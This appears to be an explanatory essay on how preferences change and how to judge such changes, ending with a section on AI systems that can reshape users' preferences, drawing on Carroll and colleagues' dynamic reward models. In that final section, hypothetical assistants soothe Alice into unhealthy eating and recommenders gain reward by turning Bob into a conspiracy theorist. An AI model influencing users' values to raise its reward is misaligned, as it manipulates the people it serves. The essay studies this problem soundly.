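Roman Weil tested more directly what people can perceive. He gave ordinary drinkers three glasses, two holding the same wine and the third a different one, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. When the wines came from a "good" and a "bad" vintage, 41% of drinkers were right, and when they were a producer's reserve and regular bottlings, 40% were. One wine in each pair cost roughly ten times as much as the other. Only about half of the drinkers who answered correctly preferred the supposedly better wine.

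Most of the correct answers were probably guesses. If a fraction *d* of drinkers can tell the vintages apart and the rest guess, then *d* + (1 − *d*)/3 = 0.41, so *d* is about 0.12. Only about 28% of the correct answers would then come from people who noticed a difference. Even if all of them preferred the good vintage, only 64% of the people who answered correctly would prefer it, assuming the guessers split evenly. Weil's results show that most ordinary drinkers miss these differences, but they are weak evidence about whether the few who notice them care.

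Teachers also change what students expect, and expectations can change how something tastes. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people drank beer with vinegar in it. Those who learned about the vinegar before tasting rated the beer lower than those who learned about it afterwards, so knowing beforehand seems to have changed how the beer tasted. In other experiments, people liked the same wine more when they thought it cost more. Similarly, a teacher who obviously reveres Haydn could make his quartets sound better to Mara before she has learned to hear any more in them.

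### Liking what one has chosen

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which choosing an option also led people to value it more and to value the rejected option less. This is evidence that people can come to like things without learning more about them, since Mara learns nothing new about a quartet by picking it over another. Kanwal and Tran report that the change is most common when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, and that it then works through learning and inference. Mara might reason, without quite noticing, that she must like Haydn because she keeps choosing him.

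In experiments on whether choosing something changes how much people like it, researchers can mistake an existing preference for a new one. Suppose Mara is distracted and rates two quartets at 5 each, although ratings of 6 and 4 would reflect how much she likes them. She chooses the one she likes more, and a week later she rates them 6 and 4. She already had this preference, but the change in her ratings makes it look as if choosing created it. Researchers can check for this by asking another group to rate both options twice before choosing. If their ratings move apart by the same amount, choosing wasn't the cause.

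Kanwal and Tran also cite a meta-analysis confirming that people persist with failing plans because of what they have already invested. This is a bigger worry for the guided year than for the app, since lessons take more effort and may cost money.

### Applying the results to Mara's two years

Mara's change was more than twenty times as large as the one Cutting produced in his lectures. The Bradley-Terry formula, which engineers use to train reward models, converts his percentages into gaps between scores. When students chose the common picture 57% of the time, its score was 0.28 above the rarer picture's, and when they chose it 48% of the time, its score was 0.08 below, so the gap moved by 0.36. In each of Mara's years, the gap moved by 8, from 3 points in favour of pop to 5 points against it.

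We can't estimate the effect of a year's exposure by multiplying the effect Cutting found for six seconds, because liking rises most steeply over the first few exposures and declines after enough of them. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain a change as large as Mara's in either year. In the guided year, the rest could come from her hearing more in the music, her teacher's enthusiasm or the effort she put in. With the app, the software may also have found clips that suited her, in which case she partly had the taste already.

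The Kinkade experiment is a problem for critics of the app. If repeated exposure makes people like bad things less, and the clips are bad, Mara's liking for them should have fallen over the year, but it rose from 2 to 9. A critic who relies on the experiment to show that people come to recognise bad art would have to count the rise in the clips' favour.

To find out what the teacher contributed, researchers could randomly assign beginners to three groups that all hear the same recordings. The first group would have a teacher who explains what to listen for, the second would have an equally enthusiastic teacher who only tells stories about the composers, and the third would have no teacher. Afterwards everyone, including those who dropped out, would listen to unfamiliar quartets, some played well and some with wrong notes and ragged timing. If only the first group could tell these apart and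 preferred the good performances, the explanations would have taught them to hear the difference and care about it.

### Experts who share the same training

Mill relied on competent judges. Agreement among such experts is good evidence when they reach their opinions separately. Suppose each of ten critics has a 70% chance of correctly saying which of two quartets is better. If we start with even odds, one critic's opinion makes them 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. If all ten judge independently and agree, the odds rise to (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to 1. If all ten learned their opinion from the same teacher, the odds are still 2.3 to 1, because we have only heard the teacher's opinion ten times. And if the teacher would have taught them to prefer that quartet whatever its quality, their agreement isn't evidence that it is better.

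Cutting describes how shared opinions of this kind could last for generations. Museums and publishers show certain pictures, and the public comes to like them, which encourages curators and authors to show them again. The pictures in the Musée d'Orsay, which holds many famous Impressionist works, appeared in books about twice as often as the others he studied. Students in his first study somewhat preferred them, but that preference disappeared once he accounted for how often the pictures appeared.

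People can also agree without any shared training. The children in Cutting's study had similar preferences at every age from six to nine, and those preferences didn't match the adults'. The children seemed to like bright colours. So when adults with very different educations agree, they may still share a bias, even though they didn't share a teacher. Their agreement is better evidence if they can also pass a blind test, such as picking out the ragged performance, and if some of them trained in a tradition that gave them no reason to favour quartets.

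Few people would be impressed if a million users of Mara's app agreed that its clips are superb, since the same software trained them all. If her teacher's friends all studied at one conservatory, their agreement about Haydn deserves the same suspicion.

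## Judging a change of preference from before or after it

Even if the experiment with three groups of beginners showed that good teaching helps people hear more in quartets, Mara would still have to decide whether to take the lessons. She values a pop concert at 5 and a quartet at 2, and expects to value them at 4 and 9 after a year with the teacher. On the usual theory of rational choice, she should act on her beliefs and values. But the lessons will change her values, and the theory doesn't specify which set she should use. Harsanyi would have her use her current values, corrected for mistakes, while others would also give some weight to her later values.

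### Choosing to become someone with different tastes

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, as becoming a parent often does. Mara can't tell beforehand how much she would enjoy quartets once her ear was trained. Even if somebody assured her that the answer was 9, that rating would reflect tastes she doesn't have now.

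Paul suggests that people can make such choices by asking whether they want to discover what the new life and the new preferences would be like. That is a reasonable motive for taking lessons, but it is an equally good one for installing the app if Mara is curious about what a year of watching clips would do to her.

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who act on a value they don't yet fully grasp. Mara might sign up for the lessons because she suspects there is something in quartets she can't hear, and wants to be able to hear it. This reason is provisional, and she expects the lessons to give her a better one. It is different from her present slight liking for quartets and from the love a trained listener has for them, which she doesn't have.

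This describes how many students start, and it identifies a difference between Mara's two years that doesn't appear in her numbers. She was trying to learn to value something with the teacher, but was only passing the time with the app. But people can aspire to a taste for something worthless, and Mara's suspicion that quartets have more to offer could come from the person selling the lessons. Someone who installs the app to find out what her friends see in it is also aspiring.

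### Giving weight to more than one self

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he has been unable to make for over a decade. He values time with his friends, and he has watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. He proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of herself as a kind of company in which her past, present and future selves take turns as chief executive, and the current one decides on behalf of them all.

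To do so, she works out how much each self would value what happens under each option, and takes a weighted average:

$$U(\text{option}) = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n$$

Here $u_i$ is the value that the self at time $i$ would put on the result of that option, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. If several results are possible, she also weights each by the probability she now gives it. Pettigrew doesn't average her past, present and future beliefs in the same way, because her present beliefs should already reflect what she knows about the others.

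Let us ignore Mara's past selves and the cost of the lessons, and suppose she will spend her evenings out at quartets if she takes the lessons and at pop concerts if she doesn't. If she takes them, her present self values the result at 2 and her later self values it at 9. If she doesn't, both selves value the result at 5.

| Weight on Mara now | Weight on Mara later | Lessons, then quartets | No lessons, then pop |
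|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 + 2.7 = 4.1 | 5 |

She should take the lessons with equal weights but not with the second set. In general, if her present self has weight α, the lessons are worth 2α + 9(1 − α), or 9 − 7α, which is more than 5 only when α is below 4/7. Counting her past self can also change the result. If last year's Mara had the same tastes as today's and all three selves count equally, the lessons are worth 13/3, or about 4.3, so she should stay with pop.

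So the answer depends almost entirely on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew would let Mara give a self more weight if she has benefited from its sacrifices, if it shares more of her memories and beliefs, or if its values are closer to hers. For the last, he uses a case from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants, and makes his wife promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. He grows more conservative as he ages and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, as if the older man had no right to release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

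Pettigrew worries that without a discount like this, people could abandon their values too easily. Someone who hates oppression could do as well by coming to accept it as by reducing it. The discount also limits the influence of extreme tastes. If a year on the app would make Mara value clips at 90 instead of 9, her later self would be further from her present one, so Pettigrew would give it less weight. But the discount applies to good training as well. The more a teacher changes a student's values, the less the student's later values count in favour of the lessons. And because Mara's numbers are the same for both years, any weights that justify the year with the teacher also justify the year on the app.

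### One scale for two selves

The calculation relies on the assumption that Mara's values before and after the lessons share a scale. Pettigrew warns that without a shared scale, averaging them would be like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures.

One proposed remedy is to assume that everybody's worst outcome is equally bad and everybody's best is equally good. If we give an evening at home 0 and each self's favourite evening 10, untrained Mara values pop at 10 and quartets at 4, and trained Mara values quartets at 10. The lessons are then worth 4α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 6α, while going without them is worth 10. She should refuse the lessons unless α, the weight of her present self, is 0, in which case the two options are equally good. On this scale nobody could gain by learning to enjoy something more than she had ever enjoyed anything, which seems a good reason to reject the scale.

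Pettigrew also rejects it, but argues that a related method can do better. Mara needs two things whose value to her hasn't changed, to serve as fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water on a temperature scale. Suppose an evening at home is worth 0 in both years and dinner with an old friend is worth 3. Suppose also that trained Mara would give up a certain dinner for a gamble between a quartet and an evening at home whenever the chance of the quartet is better than one in three. The quartet is then worth 9 on the scale she used before. But we have to assume that the dinner is still worth 3.

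Harsanyi's approach was to imagine being in each position. Mara would ask whether she would rather be her untrained self at a pop concert or her trained self at a quartet. If Paul is right, she can't imagine being her trained self well enough to answer.

### "You'll be glad you did it"

The teacher may argue more simply that if Mara takes the lessons, she will be glad she did. This is true, since she will then prefer quartets to pop. But she will also be glad if she doesn't take them, since she will still prefer pop, and she will be glad if she spends the year on the app.

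In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asked why such reasoning seems fine in some cases, as when someone goes for a run because she will be glad of it later, and terrible in others. In Pettigrew's version of the bad case, Deborah wants a child and has a virus that will clear up in three months. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She knows she would love that child and be glad she hadn't waited, since waiting would have meant having a different child. She should still wait. On Harman's account, love for a particular child makes it reasonable to be glad that the child exists, but it doesn't make the earlier decision a good one.

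Pettigrew agrees that Deborah should wait, but he thinks the reasoning is faulty even for the run, because it leaves out what the person wants now and makes the wrong comparison. When trained Mara is glad of the lessons, she is comparing quartets with pop by her trained taste, 9 against 4. The comparison that matters to the choice is between the 9 that quartets will be worth to her if she takes the lessons and the 5 that pop will be worth to her if she doesn't.

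The two comparisons can support opposite choices. Pettigrew imagines a café with two set menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and then you eat the ice cream. With the first menu you will wish you were eating the ice cream, and with the second you will be glad you aren't eating the sorbet. Yet the first is obviously the better choice, because you will love what you eat instead of hating it.

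This matters for anyone who defends an influence by citing the approval of the people it influenced. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Pettigrew reports in a later paper that they worried a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values. If a company surveyed Mara after her year on the app, she would give it a good review because the app had changed her values.

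### Fixed tastes and growing skill

All of this assumes that Mara's tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose to explain behaviour without ever assuming that. On their account, what Mara wants is not concerts as such but the appreciation of music, which she produces herself out of time and skill. Leaving out other inputs, their model is

$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(t, S)$$

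where $M$ is the music appreciation she produces, $Z$ is everything else she enjoys, $t$ is the time she spends listening, and $S$ is her skill as a listener. Her skill depends on her education and on how much music she has appreciated before. The function $U$ never changes. As her skill grows, each unit of appreciation costs her less time. She therefore listens to more music for the same reason that people buy more of anything when its price falls.

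To see how this works, give Mara ten free evenings a month, which she divides between quartets and pop. Let her appreciation of quartets be $M = St$, where $t$ is the number of quartet evenings, and let $Z = 10 - t$ be the number of pop evenings. Suppose her utility is

$$U = \sqrt{St} + \sqrt{10 - t}$$

Because of the square roots, each additional evening of one kind adds less than the one before. Her best choice is $t = 10S/(1 + S)$. If her skill is 1/4 before the lessons and 4 after them, she goes from two quartet evenings a month to eight.

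Now suppose the lessons make Mara like quartets more, and skill plays no part. Her utility is $b\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{10 - t}$, and the lessons raise $b$ from 1/2 to 2. Because $\sqrt{St}$ equals $\sqrt{S}$ times $\sqrt{t}$, this is the earlier formula with $b$ in place of $\sqrt{S}$. She again goes from two quartet evenings to eight, and her choices would match those in the skill case for any other total number of evenings.

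We can't tell from her diary which account is true, but the two accounts differ on whether the lessons were good for her. If her tastes were fixed, one utility function applies to both years, and her utility rises from about 3.5 to about 7.1. If her tastes changed, we have to choose whether to judge by her taste before the lessons or after them. By her earlier taste, eight quartets and two pop concerts are worth about 2.8, less than the 3.5 she got from two quartets and eight pop concerts.

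A critic in Mises Daily complained that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition. They admit that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask economists to judge it by how useful it is. That is a fair defence of a method for predicting what people will buy, but it gives Mara no reason to believe that her later choices reveal what she wanted all along. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) treats the effects of past experience and social influence as two stocks of capital, and uses them to analyse advertising and peer pressure. If even advertising adds to a person's capital, it's hard to think of a change in behaviour that would count as a change of taste. Outside evidence can help, such as a test of whether Mara now hears things she used to miss.

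The model does offer one way to separate good training from bad. Stigler and Becker call an addiction *beneficial* if past consumption makes a person better at producing what she enjoys, and *harmful* if it makes her worse. Heroin users get less and less euphoria from each dose, so they can use more heroin while getting less euphoria overall. Clips might work the same way. If each clip comes to amuse Mara half as much, and she settles for 80% of the amusement she used to get, she will watch 60% more clips, which to an observer would look like a growing love of clips.

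Stigler and Becker suggest telling beneficial addictions from harmful ones by demand, which should be sensitive to price for the beneficial kind and insensitive for the harmful kind. If the app started charging for each clip and Mara watched nearly as many, that would be some evidence of a harmful addiction, although people also keep buying things they love. But Stigler and Becker hold that even a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped him. On their view, then, classing Mara's habit as a harmful addiction would not justify overruling her if she foresaw the consequences.

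### A stable ranking behind changing tastes

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change and looks for something stable behind them. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares the difficulty to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Such a rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed.

He hypothesises that people come to favour whatever they already have. He calls such preferences "adaptive", in a wider sense than the fox's adjustment to grapes he can't reach. His other term, *preference conservatism*, avoids confusing the two. Suppose someone used to basket *x* would rather have basket *y*. Her preferences are conservative if she still prefers *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. For example, someone with conservative preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris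 after settling there. Fixed preferences are a special case.

Von Weizsäcker then considers sequences in which a person moves from one basket to another, gets used to it, and moves again, accepting each step as an improvement by the tastes she has when she takes it. One might fear that such steps could lead her in a circle, so that after a series of improvements she was back where she started. His first theorem rules this out for conservative preferences under three further conditions:

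- Continuity: a slight change in the baskets or in her tastes never reverses a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: she always prefers more of everything.
- Regularity: take all the mixtures of two goods that she likes exactly as much as a given basket. If her tastes change, the new set of such mixtures is either the same as the old one or has only that basket in common with it.

With more than two goods, he adds a condition that lets her replace a roundabout route with a more direct one.

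His second theorem is a converse. Suppose that a series of accepted improvements never leads back to the basket it started from, and that, at given prices, a person's purchases eventually settle at the same basket whatever her initial tastes. Then there is a fixed ranking of baskets, and she can get from one basket to another by accepted improvements exactly when the second ranks higher.

We can check this with a version of his own two-good example. Suppose that Mara has been going to $q$ quartets and $p$ pop concerts a year, and someone offers her $q'$ quartets and $p'$ pop concerts instead. Let her tastes be such that she likes a basket better the lower its value of

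$$\frac{q/p}{q'} + \frac{1}{p'}$$

The ratio $q/p$ represents habit, since the more quartets she is used to, the more it matters to her not to be short of them. Her present basket gives $2/p$, so she accepts the offer when

$$\frac{q}{q'} + \frac{p}{p'} < 2$$

Suppose she is used to 2 quartets and 8 pop concerts. She would refuse 9 quartets and 4 pop concerts, because 2/9 + 8/4 is about 2.22. But she would accept 4 quartets and 6 pop concerts, because 2/4 + 8/6 is about 1.83. Once she is used to those, she would accept the 9 quartets and 4 pop concerts she would have refused at the start, because 4/9 + 6/4 is about 1.94.

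She can't get back by the same means. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so if $q/q' + p/p'$ is less than 2, then $q'p'$ must be greater than $qp$. Every step she accepts therefore raises the number of quartets multiplied by the number of pop concerts, here from 16 to 24 to 36. That product gives the fixed ranking, although Mara never uses it to choose.

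Preferences that change with experience aren't always conservative. If Mara always longed for pop after a year of quartets and for quartets after a year of pop, she would accept a switch every January and be back where she began every two years. Von Weizsäcker deals with the ordinary wish for variety by adding up consumption over longer periods, so that fish today and meat tomorrow count as one diet, but this is less convincing when the switches are a year apart.

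Conservatism isn't enough by itself, as he shows with an example that we can adapt to Mara. Suppose she can have only pop, only quartets or only clips, and her tastes work like this:

| What she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Pop | quartets, pop, clips |
| Quartets | clips, quartets, pop |
| Clips | pop, clips, quartets |

She never regrets a move she has made, so her preferences are conservative. Yet she will move from pop to quartets, from quartets to clips, and from clips back to pop. The theorem doesn't apply because she has only three options and no mixtures of them, so the conditions about small changes and indifference can't rule out this cycle.

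If Mara gets to a basket full of clips by small steps, each of which she accepts, that basket ranks above the one she started with, but only in the sense that such a path exists. To conclude that she is better off, von Weizsäcker relies on his Improvement Axiom, that people would rather follow a path of improvements than stay where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way. He considers this a weak assumption. It is plausible for someone whose income is rising, but someone who could see the whole year on the app in advance might well refuse the first step.

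He also praises entrepreneurs who introduce products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of once they have them. That approval is weak evidence that the product was an improvement, because if people come to favour whatever they already have, many would also have approved of going without the product. In his paper's model, tastes depend only on a person's own past consumption, so the model leaves out the influence of a teacher who explains what to listen for or a company that picks the clips.

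### Caring about which tastes one has

In most of these calculations, Mara's present self values an evening at a quartet at 2. That value reflects her current tastes, but it may not reflect what she thinks of becoming a person who loves quartets. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, calls the first kind of preference *limited* because it compares situations while holding the person's tastes fixed. *Extended* preferences compare combinations of a situation and a set of tastes, so they include her higher-order preferences.

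The distinction can change Pettigrew's calculation, because he wants the description of each outcome to include everything that any of the selves cares about. Suppose that Mara admires serious listeners and would value being one, with quartets to go to, at 7. She thinks little of people who spend every evening on clips and would value being one of them at 1. With equal weights, the lessons are now worth 8, the app is worth 5, and staying as she is remains worth 5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they are worth 7.6, 3.4 and 5. The calculation now ranks the lessons above the app, even though it doesn't assume that quartets are better than clips. If her friends had taught her to admire clip-watchers and despise quartets, the ranking would be reversed.

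Voorhoeve thinks these extended preferences matter a great deal. Being committed to art or to a friend involves wanting to go on caring about them. He argues that someone who ranked possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them couldn't be committed to anything in this way.

Some writers still treat cheap tastes as an advantage. An essay published by the economics institute AIER describes an imaginary shop that sells preferences, where a sensible customer on a small income would buy a taste for potato chips rather than one for caviar. In *The Taste Approach*, Otterholt suggests making cheaper tastes an aim of policy. He expresses well-being as income divided by the cost of a person's tastes, so halving the cost does as much good as doubling the income, without using up more of the planet's resources. This is a fair reason for Mara to think twice about quartets if tickets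 are expensive. But it would also be a reason for an artist to stop caring about art, which Voorhoeve argues the artist may reasonably regard as a loss.

Voorhoeve's main example is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would come to have a banker's values. On a scale from 0 for the worst life to 1 for the best, the artist now rates his own life 0.8 and the banker's life, with a banker's values, 0.3. After the change, he would rate the banker's life 1. Voorhoeve assumes that the man is fully informed and calm throughout, and that nobody has coerced or manipulated him, so we can't dismiss either rating as a mistake.

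If we measure each life by the values the artist would have while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. We would then have to tell him that whatever helps him remain an artist is worth less to him than whatever would turn him into a banker. If we instead measure both lives by his present values as an artist, he will be badly off as a banker, at 0.3, even while he sincerely judges that he has the best life open to him, because we would be assessing him by values he has given up.

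Averaging the two, as Pettigrew might, doesn't satisfy Voorhoeve either. If the man was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, and we weight his values by how long he held them, evening classes in art appreciation could improve his welfare even though he now sees no value in them. Pettigrew wants to tell a person how to choose, and she can set her own weights. But Voorhoeve wants a public standard for comparing how well off people are, so a government using it to compare two citizens has to set the weights for both.

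The problem arises only when extended preferences change. If Mara only ever cares about how much she enjoys her evenings, that standard stays the same while her taste in music changes, and she can use it to judge the lessons before or after she takes them. Voorhoeve's argument applies to people who care about more than enjoyment, as he thinks most people do.

Voorhoeve concludes that preference satisfaction is a worse measure of welfare than it looks, and suggests using a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. The list would include health, leisure, time with family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours. It would also include the conditions people need to keep or develop the tastes they want to have, so Mara would have a complaint if the app wore down a taste she wanted to keep. Critics usually object that such lists override people's own views of their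 welfare, and he replies that no measure can fully respect those views once they change. His case against preference satisfaction is stronger than his case for the list, because somebody still has to decide how much leisure counts against success, and the artist and the banker would decide differently.

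## Which preferences a system serves when it can change them

Voorhoeve's government has to choose between the artist's values and the banker's, but it didn't turn the artist into a banker. An AI system that picks someone's music or videos for years, by contrast, helps determine which values she ends up with.

A system that can change a person's preferences needs more guidance than an instruction to serve the informed ones, as an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If Alice has forgotten what her doctor said, the assistant can remind her. But she may remember the advice and care less about her health than she used to. The earlier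 and later Alice are then equally well informed but want different things, so more information won't settle which of them the assistant should obey.

The assistant may also have caused the change. Suppose engineers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice now eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

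If the assistant soothed Alice with falsehoods, the remedy is fairly clear. Carroll and colleagues suggest that engineers could score each action as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so that a system gains nothing by deceiving her. They also think it would be strange to say that someone's values had changed when only her beliefs had. But an assistant could change what Alice cares about without telling her anything false, for example by always talking about the pleasures of food and never about her heart.

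*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, separates beliefs from values in its instructions for classifying conversations. One category covers false beliefs that a user has taken on, and another covers value judgments that the AI has shifted in a way the user doesn't endorse or that conflicts with her "authentic values". Under the instructions, some shifts in values are appropriate, since people refine their values through reflection and dialogue. Both categories require knowledge of the facts, but the second also requires a view about which values are authentically the user's.

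In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that preferences can't be the target of alignment for an assistant with a broad range of tasks. They argue that once a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what aligning a system with her would mean.

### A reward function that can change

A *reward function* gives a number to each thing a system might do. Engineers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to another, and one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

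$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of external situations and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of states the person can be in, and each state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next situation and the person's next state, given the current ones and the system's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as her surroundings.

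The state $\theta$ includes anything in the person that affects her evaluations, including beliefs, moods and biases. Carroll and colleagues would rather separate preferences from the rest, but they point out that current methods of learning a reward function from feedback mix them.

Each reward function can also score actions that the system takes while the person is in another state. Untrained Mara, for example, can have a view about what the system should play for trained Mara. If engineers included Mara's taste among the facts of the situation and used one reward function that depended on it, they would still have to decide which Mara's view counts at each step. Such a function would most naturally be read as using the view Mara holds at that step, which is only one of the options.

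To say that a system influenced Mara, we need something to compare her with. Carroll and colleagues use a no-action baseline, meaning the way her reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it influences her if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences of states:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

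Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system counts rewards. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences the person.

This definition doesn't require an intention to influence. If engineers reward a system only for acting at random, and random actions happen to change people's tastes, the objective creates an influence incentive. Keeping someone's taste fixed when it would otherwise have changed also counts as influence. The baseline can be hard to specify, since a recommendation app that recommends nothing isn't doing its job. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

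### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy videos. Showing him the videos turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his old self. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him the videos |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he is now** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

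Bob currently wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist who would enjoy them. If he became one, he would want the system always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best under both reward functions, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*.

Suppose the system maximises the total of the scores that Bob gives each action when the system takes it. The first showing scores $-100$, because Bob hasn't changed yet, and every later showing scores $100$. Over $H$ steps, always showing the videos totals $-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$, while leaving him alone totals $10H$.

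| Horizon | Always show the videos | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

So influencing Bob earns the system more reward than leaving him alone if it plans at least three steps ahead. This is true even if the system places no value on conspiracy theories and is always right about what Bob currently wants.

Someone might object that the numbers were chosen to produce this result. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his −100 should become more negative as the horizon lengthens, so that influencing him is never the best choice. Carroll and colleagues answer that present Bob would then be setting his score in response to the conspiracy theorist's, like a voter who exaggerates to get his way. The conspiracy theorist could exaggerate in return, and neither would have a reason to stop. They also say that the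 numbers stand for whatever a reward-learning method would produce from Bob's feedback in each state, and nothing guarantees that such a method would put both states on the same scale.

### The same numbers with a music teacher

The same numbers can describe a different case. An AI music tutor can leave Mara alone or make her spend an hour listening closely to a quartet. At first she hates the listening and scores it −100, while she scores being left alone 10. After one session she starts to hear what is going on in the music. She now scores further sessions 100 and being left alone −100, because she would be miserable without them. If the tutor skips a session, her new taste lapses.

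| | Leave Mara alone | Make her listen |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara untrained** | 10 | −100 |
| **Mara trained** | −100 | 100 |

This is formally the same problem as Bob's, and teaching her also becomes worthwhile from the third step. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would want the tutor to keep teaching. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the point with a personal trainer. Diana, tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired.

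Bob's and Mara's cases have the same actions, transitions and reward functions, so a rule that uses only these must have the system influence both of them or neither. If the right answer is to teach Mara and leave Bob alone, any objective based only on this formal structure will produce the wrong behaviour in at least one case, whichever one engineers choose. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct behaviour may not be identifiable from the formal structure, even if a correct behaviour exists.

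One reply is that the description must have left something out. For example, the conspiracy videos contain falsehoods, and trained Mara can hear the viola. If we add these facts, the two problems are no longer identical. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact and get people's scores to reflect how much each one matters. They are probably right about a system that handles hobbies, politics and religion at once. For a single music tutor, though, the reply is useful because it gives engineers a reason to record what Mara can hear as well as what she likes.

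*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also separates "legitimate" changes, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones that it might ignore. It argues that we need to understand what produced a change before we can decide whether the system should follow it. If someone's later moral judgments differ because he has had time to form them properly, the system should use the later ones. This helps with people who were distracted or hurried, but it doesn't settle the case in which Mara knows exactly how the app produced her taste, since her friends could agree on the mechanism and still disagree about whether the change was legitimate.

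### Eight ways to choose whose score counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose score counts. To apply them to Mara, suppose her usual values apply to whole years, so that she gives a year of pop concerts 5 and a year of quartets 2 before training, and 4 and 9 after it. Each year a system chooses how she spends her evenings. Without it, she would keep going to pop concerts. One year of guided quartets gives her the trained taste permanently.

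In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score the reward function $R_\theta$ gives to what happens in year $t$, with years numbered from 0 to $H-1$. Where outcomes are uncertain, the system maximises the expected value. The last two columns compare two years of quartets with two years of pop.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Quartets | Pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | 2 + 9 = 11 | 10 |
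| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | 9 + 9 = 18 | 10 |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 |
| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | 4 | 10 |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that don't influence her | ruled out | 10 |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one year at a time | 2 in the first year | 5 in the first year |
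| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$, for a chosen state $\theta^*$ | 4 or 18 | 10 or 8 |
| Unanimous | a policy that every reachable $R_\theta$ scores at least as high as doing nothing | 4 and 18 | 10 and 8 |

If we replace the quartets with the app's clips, every number stays the same. So if giving Mara a taste for quartets serves the system's objective, giving her a taste for clips serves it equally well, unless someone adds a further judgment.

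### Letting the present or the final Mara judge

The real-time objective scores each year by the preferences Mara has that year. It resembles Heathwood's version of the view that present preferences decide, which counts a person's attractions whenever she has them. It would count Mara's trained preference after either year. But it also gives the system a reason to create that preference, because the 9 in the second year more than makes up for the 2 in the first. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this objective, since users' clicks reflect what they want at the time.

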